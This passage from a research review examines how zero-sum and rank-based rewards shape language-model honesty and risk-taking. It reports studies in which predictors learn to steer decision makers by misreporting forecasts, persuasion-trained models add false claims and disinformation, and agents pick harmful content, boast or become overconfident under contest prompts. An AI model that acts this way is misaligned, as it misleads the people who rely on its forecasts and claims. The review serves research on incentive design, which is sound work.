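| | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
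| Math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Six other sets of questions, after training on factual questions | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second reward made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, although its calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the first model was rewarded only for correctness and wasn't trained to state its confidence. The second model also learned to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip this discussion, its calibration error on the factual questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the first model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

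Damani and colleagues used GRPO with groups of 32 answers, without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Their model learned good calibration while being trained on how each answer's reward compared with the others in its group. Together with the results of Bereket and Leskovec, this suggests that subtracting the group's mean reward does not harm calibration when the underlying reward is an absolute proper score.

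### When the reward depends on the group

As long as each reward depends only on its own answer, the honesty proof for difference scoring explains why subtracting the mean is harmless.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows, however, that correct answers to hard questions get too little credit in the groups the model learns from. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, because subtracting the group's mean leaves zero for each answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and tries it twice. A correct answer should get 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but if the other attempt failed, the group's mean is 0.5 and the correct answer gets only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This bias affects how much the model learns from easy and hard questions, but it creates no incentive to misreport a probability.

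Some rewards do depend on the rest of the group. For example, a developer who wants varied answers might give each answer a bonus for differing from the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group's mean reward changes what the model learns in such cases.

In a group of K answers, subtracting the mean has the same effect, apart from scale, as rewarding each answer with

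its own reward − (the sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1).

An answer's effect on the others' rewards therefore has a weight of −1/(K − 1), whereas raising the group's average reward would require a weight of +1. Because the weight is negative, an answer can do better by lowering the others' rewards, which makes the group a zero-sum tournament.

With two answers, a bonus for being different has no effect. Suppose two equally good answers each earn 0.8 if they are the same and 2.4 if they differ. The two rewards are equal either way, so subtracting their mean leaves zero.

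Gao and colleagues tested the theory on survey questions from many countries. They had a language model with 9 billion parameters answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, aiming for its answers to have the same distribution as the real population's. The reward for each answer was twice the share of the population that had given it, minus the share of the other answers in its group that were the same.

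Suppose 60% of people say yes and 40% say no. If the model gives one answer of each kind, the yes earns 1.2 and the no earns 0.8, so the model learns to say yes more often. If it says yes twice, each answer earns only 0.2 because of the penalty for matching, but subtracting the mean removes that penalty, so nothing stops the model from always saying yes.

The third column below gives the result of applying Gao and colleagues' formula to this question. The last column gives the average squared error they measured on 510 new survey questions. They tested the trained models after 200 training steps.

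| Method | Weight on the other rewards | Predicted share of yes answers (correct: 60%) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.20 |
| GRPO, 2 answers | −1 | 100% | 0.49 |
| GRPO, 4 answers | −1/3 | 80% | 0.18 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | −1/7 | 73% | 0.18 |
| Group's mean not subtracted | 0 | 70% | 0.13 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 answers | +1 | 60% | 0.08 |

With groups of two answers, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test questions, at least 90% of its answers were the same. Larger groups prevented most of the damage, but the error was no lower with eight answers than with four, although the formula predicts it should be. These versions of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. Adding the division changed the error only slightly, to 0.51 with two answers and 0.21 with four, so leaving out the division does not solve this problem.

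Gao and colleagues propose a fix called Team-GRPO, which credits each answer for what it adds to the group by comparing the group's average reward with the average without that answer. When there are only two answers, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO instead credits each answer with the sum of both rewards, minus an estimate of that sum that doesn't depend on that answer.

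Similar results appeared in open-ended writing, where the reward combined quality and variety. The untrained model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers in ten attempts at a prompt. GRPO with groups of two reduced this to 2.7, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten attempts. However, its first answers had an average quality score of 9.0, compared with 8.5 for Team-GRPO, so a developer who needs only one good answer may prefer ordinary GRPO.

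Team-GRPO would not help with a pool-share payment, because the rewards always add up to the same total and Team-GRPO can't raise the group's average. Ordinary GRPO would still train the model to increase each answer's share by reducing the others'. None of these studies trained a model on such a payment, so it is still untested whether this payment would lead to the gambling that theory predicts for betting pools.

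### Using zero-sum rewards to prevent steering

A zero-sum reward can also remove a harmful incentive for an AI system to steer people toward actions whose results are easy to predict. This incentive arises when someone asks the system to predict the result of each of several actions and then takes the one with the best predicted result, because only the prediction for that action can be scored.

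*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which action A has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action B has a 25% chance. If a single predictor reports both chances honestly, the person choosing between them takes A, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the person takes B, and its honest 25% forecast for B has an expected score of −0.56. The lie raises the expected score because B's outcome is less uncertain than A's. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent this for a single predictor if the person always takes the action that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike.

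Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors and rewarding each by difference scoring. If their forecasts for an action differ, the person believes the most favorable one. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the person takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and every predictor reports honestly on that action.

Suppose both predictors forecast 25% for B but lie and say that A has a 20% chance. The person takes B, and each predictor earns zero because their forecasts are equally good. If one switches to an honest 50% for A, the person believes it and takes A. The honest predictor then expects to beat the other's 20% forecast by 0.22, so lying together is not an equilibrium. Exaggerating B's chance isn't an equilibrium either. If the person takes B because of an exaggerated forecast, at least one predictor can switch to an honest forecast for B without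 changing the decision, and expect to earn a positive amount.

When both predictors are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever action the person takes, so neither has a reason to prefer an action whose outcome is easier to predict. Hudson assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, so honest predictors agree. In the earlier example, difference scoring gave an agent a motive to prevent an event because the agents disagreed, and one of them stood to gain if the other turned out to be wrong.

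Hudson also proves that any rule that gives this guarantee and treats all actions, outcomes and predictors alike must have zero-sum payments. A possible alternative is a rule that treats outcomes differently. The person could pay a predictor according to how good the result is, for example, but would then have to say how much each outcome is worth.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. He designed the training to account for how the model's predictions affected the decision, so the model could learn to steer it. When training rewarded only the model's own accuracy, its predictions became very accurate for the chosen actions but much less accurate across all actions, and the simulated decision maker's results stopped improving. With a zero-sum reward, both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

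In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. One version of the zero-sum reward reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive to steer. This version compared two different predictions from the same model, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout). The results hardly changed when Hudson used the Brier score or more than two predictors. But a toy simulation cannot show whether a large language model would respond the same way.

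Unequal predictors are a serious problem for this method. Suppose both predictors know that A has a 50% chance of a good outcome, but the second wrongly believes that B has a 5% chance instead of 25%. If both report honestly, the person takes A and each predictor earns zero. The first predictor could instead claim that B has a 51% chance, so that the person takes B, which halves their chance of a good outcome. The first predictor expects to gain 0.08 from this because the second's forecast for B is even worse.

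A possible reply is to use two copies of one model and make small random changes to each copy's input or internal activity, so that neither has a predictable advantage. Hudson's dropout experiment is a version of this, and the small differences in information did not lead to dishonesty. A developer who trains both predictors could use this approach, but it would not help in an open contest between agents from different companies. Random changes might also affect one copy's forecast much more than the other's. Hudson leaves a general proof for predictors with different information to future work.

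### Training to win an audience

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but many competing AI agents will try to persuade people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority chose.

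In effect, two copies of one model compete for a prize based on rank. A second training method also taught the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

After training, the models won between 50% and 58% of comparisons against the untrained models, depending on the task and the method. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The trained models also produced more harmful content in most categories, according to another language model that checked the texts.

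| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after (two methods) | Llama, before | Llama, after (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
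| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.7%, 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2%, 1.4% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The models made claims like this despite instructions to be truthful.

El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look more consistent than it is. The 188.6% rise it reports in social media disinformation was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts, while disinformation fell in the other model. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in campaign disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, trained with a different method.

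The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members El and Zou described by age, income and similar facts instead of with short biographies. Compared with the untrained models, misleading sales claims still increased by an average of 18%, and populist language by an average of 19%. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%.

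The experiment also has no group trained on an absolute reward. El and Zou compared models trained in two ways on the audience's choice with models without this training, so their results can't show whether competition caused the extra falsehoods. Exaggeration can make a sales pitch more persuasive even without a rival pitch, so a model trained to please an audience might learn to exaggerate anyway. To separate the two causes, researchers could show each simulated customer a single pitch and train a second model on the pitches that most customers would buy from. They could then compare how often this model and the competitively trained one make false claims when the two are equally persuasive.

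## Experiments with language-model agents that compete

A developer can also make a model compete without training it, by describing a contest in its instructions, usually with an imaginary prize. These experiments show how models respond to a described contest, which may differ from how they would behave after training for one.

A clean test of how competition affects agents would give them the same decisions under two rules, one that rewards their own results and one that rewards only beating the others. Most of the experiments below put every agent in competition and compare the models with one another, so they can't isolate that effect.

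### Attitudes to risk without a rival

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how much risk models take when they have no competitors. In the basic test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that refuses a sure 9 tokens but accepts 10 has a switching point of 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. A lower switching point means more caution.

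The switching point for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the expected values and pick the larger one. Among nine models choosing for themselves, the switching points ranged from 9.1 for Claude Opus 5 to 10.4 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Some models were more cautious when the test had them choose for a person. Kimi K3 switched at 7.8 instead of 9.6, and Claude Opus 5 at 8.0 instead of 9.1, while GPT-5.6 did not change. The four frontier models tested on dollar gambles also became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of a gamble's expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million.

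A model that only calculates expected value is close to the risk-neutral agent in contest theory, which should gamble when only first place wins a prize. Suppose a rival already has 12 tokens and only the higher total wins. A sure 11 tokens would then be worthless, while the gamble would win half the time, even though it averages only 10 tokens. A model that kept taking the 11 tokens would be ignoring the prize rule. None of the gambles in the benchmark included a rival, so we don't know which models would switch to the gamble.

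### Development races

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which two companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company can work safely and advance by 1, or work unsafely, advance by 1.5 and earn more points immediately. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front then wins 100 points, and tied companies split them. But a winner may lose everything it has earned, with a probability equal to the share of rounds it played unsafely multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

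The prize makes a little risk very attractive. If both companies play safely for nine rounds, the average length of a race, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one plays unsafely just once, it takes the whole prize and expects about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both play unsafely in every round with the same maximum risk, each expects only about 7 points.

In an earlier experiment with about 340 people, players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model had 60 records of play. The averages don't show differences in strategy. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people responded most to what their opponent had just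 done.

People also tended to take more risk when they were behind, as the theory of rank prizes predicts. GPT-5-nano showed a similar pattern in races among three to five companies. It chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about equally often in both positions, 84% of the time when leading and 87% when last.

But the difference for GPT-5-nano may not come from whether a company is ahead or behind. Companies tied for first count as leaders, so a race in which everyone plays safely adds only safe choices to the data on leaders. Unsafe choices also move companies into the lead, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Pham and colleagues use this bias to explain why GPT-5-nano's leaders took more risk than its trailing companies when the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking.

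Such descriptions had a much larger effect than position. Changing the executive from the most cautious type to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no relationship with how they played.

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Newer models are probably better at the calculation, but the test did not include them.

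Every player in these races had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Players in a control group could each play the same game alone and win the prize if their company reached a fixed distance.

### Poker with copies and with strangers

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the opponents but kept the rules the same. Six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em, first at tables with six copies of the same model and then at tables with one of each. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands in each setting. Players started with 1,000 chips each.

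| Model | Hands won, against copies | Hands won, mixed table | Average chips won per winning hand, against copies | Average chips won per winning hand, mixed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 30.8% | 413 | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 19.2% | 205 | 168 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 18.7% | 165 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.9% | 12.9% | 62 | 125 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0% | 12.1% | 25 | 100 |
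| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 8.1% | 28 | 163 |

When a model plays against copies of itself, each player wins about a sixth of the hands, however boldly the model plays. GPT-5.4 was the boldest and voluntarily put money into about 45% of hands, compared with roughly 20% for the three most cautious models. When different models played at the same table, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini, which was already cautious, became more cautious. The other four models did not change significantly.

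GPT-5.4 won far more hands at the mixed table, but its average win was less than a third as large, probably because cautious rivals folded early and left it many small pots. Multiplying the two columns gives winnings of roughly 4,000 chips per 100 hands, more than any other model's. But these figures leave out the chips it lost in other hands, so the table doesn't show whether its bold play was profitable.

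The experiment shows that a model's risk-taking can depend on its opponents, but not that zero-sum rewards increase it, because poker is zero-sum at both kinds of table. In another test, one player started with fewer chips than the others, and most models then played more cautiously. A prize for rank would encourage more risk, but poker players normally try to win chips, so caution could be reasonable here.

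### Giving up points to stay ahead

A model may care about its standing even when the rules don't reward it. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested this by letting eight models divide points between themselves and another model. In one version, the choices were:

| Choice | Points for itself | Points for the other model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
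| D | −3 | −5 |

A model that maximizes only its own points should choose A. Each model made a first choice, was told whether it was ahead or behind, and could then revise its choice. It could revise again after seeing what the other model had supposedly chosen.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, including before they knew their standing. They gave up one point to finish ahead, which left the other model five points worse off. In one exchange, Qwen3-30B started with A but switched to C after its opponent chose aggressively, giving up four of its own points. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes accepted losses to impose larger ones, while Grok 3 mini mostly maximized its own points.

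Ramamoorthy and colleagues attribute motives to some of these choices that can't be confirmed from the points. Mistral Small also reliably chose B, but they call it cooperative because it talked about fairness. When Claude and DeepSeek chose B and gave ethical reasons, the researchers took this as a sign that such reasons can hide competitive motives. They also describe the gap between the two scores as constant in this version, but the model ends up two points behind if it chooses A and two points ahead otherwise.

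The opening prompt presented the game as an evaluation, and another model was always present. Some models may therefore have treated winning as the expected goal. The game also involves no chance, so a preference for B shows a concern for relative standing but not a willingness to gamble.

A model's behavior can depend a good deal on whether the prompt states the goal. Huynh (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game where members of a group contribute to avoid a shared loss. Four kept contributing when there was no risk of a loss, although this could not improve their own payoff. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced these contributions for most of them, but a more neutral prompt did not. An experiment on rank prizes would also need to state the goal clearly, because a model may understand a payoff rule without trying to maximize its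 payoff.

### A risky strategy that earned less

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose memes to post on simulated online forums, where they earned points called karma. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or false claims about a public figure. In most events the harmful meme could earn the most karma, but moderators had a 30% chance of removing it. The models were told that memes could be removed, but not what the exact payoffs were. In every event, the harmful meme was the worse choice on average.

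The models played alone under ordinary conditions, alone under a rule that eliminated them if they earned too little, and in a tournament where all ten could see one another's karma.

| | Alone | Alone, with elimination | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices, average of ten models | 43% | 58% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 50% |
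| Gemma3-27B | 72% | 85% | 92% |

The threat of elimination led every model to choose harmful memes more often. In the tournament, six models chose them more often than when playing alone, and four chose them less often. The tournament also penalized agents that posted to the same forum in the same round, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of competition. Still, the results give little sign that visible rivals generally make models take more of this kind of risk.

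Taking the risk also did not improve results. The three models with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places in the tournament, and the two with the most came last. Sakib and colleagues estimate that nine of the ten would have earned more if they had replaced their harmful memes with good harmless ones. This counts against the simple view that competition leads agents to take risks and the risk-takers win.

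Sakib and colleagues chose payoffs that made the harmful memes a bad bet. An agent far behind in a contest for first place might still gamble on them, but the models did not seem to reason this way. The researchers report that agents above and below the median standing chose harmful memes about equally often, 37.2% and 37.8% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 46% average in the tournament results, so some caution is warranted.

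Agents also chose harmful memes 63% of the time after a removal, compared with 35% after a round without one. The models that post the most harmful memes also have the most removals, so this difference may not mean that agents were chasing losses.

The company nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a trading contest in real markets. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that each of six models started the first season with $10,000. After about two weeks, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and GPT-5 had $4,126. In one mode of a later season, models received information about their standing. But a single run on volatile assets is weak evidence about either skill or attitudes to risk, and the first season had no comparison group without rivals.

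### Confidence in debates

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue for and against policy proposals in three-round debates. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100% and the average across all debaters should be 50%.

The controls used copies of one model as opponents. In one control, the prompt stated that each side had exactly a 50% chance. In another, the two sides could see each other's numbers. Each condition had 60 debates.

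| Condition | Average confidence, first speech | Average confidence, last speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies with public numbers | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

These models were overconfident, and reading the other side's arguments made them more so. College debaters are overconfident too, with an average confidence of about 65% in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite.

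Competition may not have caused the rise in confidence, however. Every condition was a competitive debate, so the experiment did not measure how confident the same models would be without an opponent. A model that has just written three speeches for one side may become more confident in that side even without a reward for winning. Asking models to consider why the opponent could win reduced the rise to about 3 points, which suggests that one-sided reasoning contributes to it.

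The models' stated confidence doesn't look much like bluffing. A model trying to intimidate its rival should state a higher number when the rival can see it, but the public numbers started slightly lower than the private ones. Prasad and Nguyen also asked the models to think of the number as a dollar bet, so some may have reported how much they wanted to stake instead of their chance of winning.

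One missing control is a copy of the model that did not take part in the debate but reads the transcript and estimates each side's chance of winning. If its estimates added up to about 100%, taking part would be the likely source of the extra confidence. Another group could argue for one side without being told that there would be a winner, which would separate the effect of competing from the effect of making a case.

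### Telling debaters that only one can win

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to switching competition on and off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed the same kinds of task with and without a prompt describing the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would receive nothing and be removed from the platform.

Another language model then rated their answers for four kinds of competitive behavior: flattery, inflammatory language, attacks on others and exaggerated claims about their own work.

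| Task | Measure of quality | Quality, ordinary discussion | Quality, zero-sum prompt | Competitive behavior, ordinary discussion | Competitive behavior, zero-sum prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Open research questions | Factual support | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays | Factual support | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

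The prompt had its largest effects on tasks with no single correct answer. The models' exaggerated claims about their own work increased the most. Accuracy on search questions fell slightly, and this loss almost disappeared with ten models instead of four (0.23).

Adding an impartial judge, which commented on the answers after each round, reduced the competitive behavior. On research questions it also raised the score for factual support from 0.10 to 0.21. But accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 0.10.

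This is reasonable evidence that a prompt's wording can make models boast more and support their claims less. It is weaker evidence about zero-sum rewards, because the prompt combined a contest with a threat of removal. In the meme experiment, Sakib and colleagues found that the elimination rule caused most of the increase in harmful choices, while the reward and threatening language mattered less. The threat of removal may therefore explain much of the boasting too. A version with one winner and no removal would help separate the effect of the contest from that of the threat.

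A model could boast about its answer and still give a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Ma and colleagues did not ask for such estimates.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned language-model agents to a rank prize or an absolute proper score and then compared the probabilities they report, though a limited search could have missed one. The closest work leaves out at least one part of this comparison. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, compares five proper scores as training rewards for one model but does not include a rank prize. The resulting forecasters differed even though all five scores reward honesty. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ran 999 winner-take-all games among 49 models and measured how often they won, but not how much risk they took or how confident they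 were.

In a simple experiment, researchers could give copies of one model the same questions and news, and randomly assign each copy to absolute scoring, difference scoring or a winner-take-all prize. Using the Brier score in all three groups would ensure that differences between them did not come from the scoring formula. The researchers could also divide the agents competing for the prize at random, telling some that they were far ahead and others that they were far behind. In theory, risk-neutral agents should report honestly under absolute and difference scoring, but in the prize contest those far behind should exaggerate and those far ahead should hedge.

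Researchers could compare the agents' reports before the events happened. Because the agents would be copies with the same information, any consistent difference between their average reports under different rules would come from the rules or from how the prompt described the rules. If reports on the same question typically varied by 10 percentage points, 200 independent reports under each rule would measure the average difference to within about 2 points.

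The agents should also answer a few questions about the payoffs, so that researchers can tell a model that ignores the prize from one that doesn't understand it. Afterward, each agent could give a second, private forecast scored only on accuracy, which would help distinguish deliberate exaggeration from sincere overconfidence.
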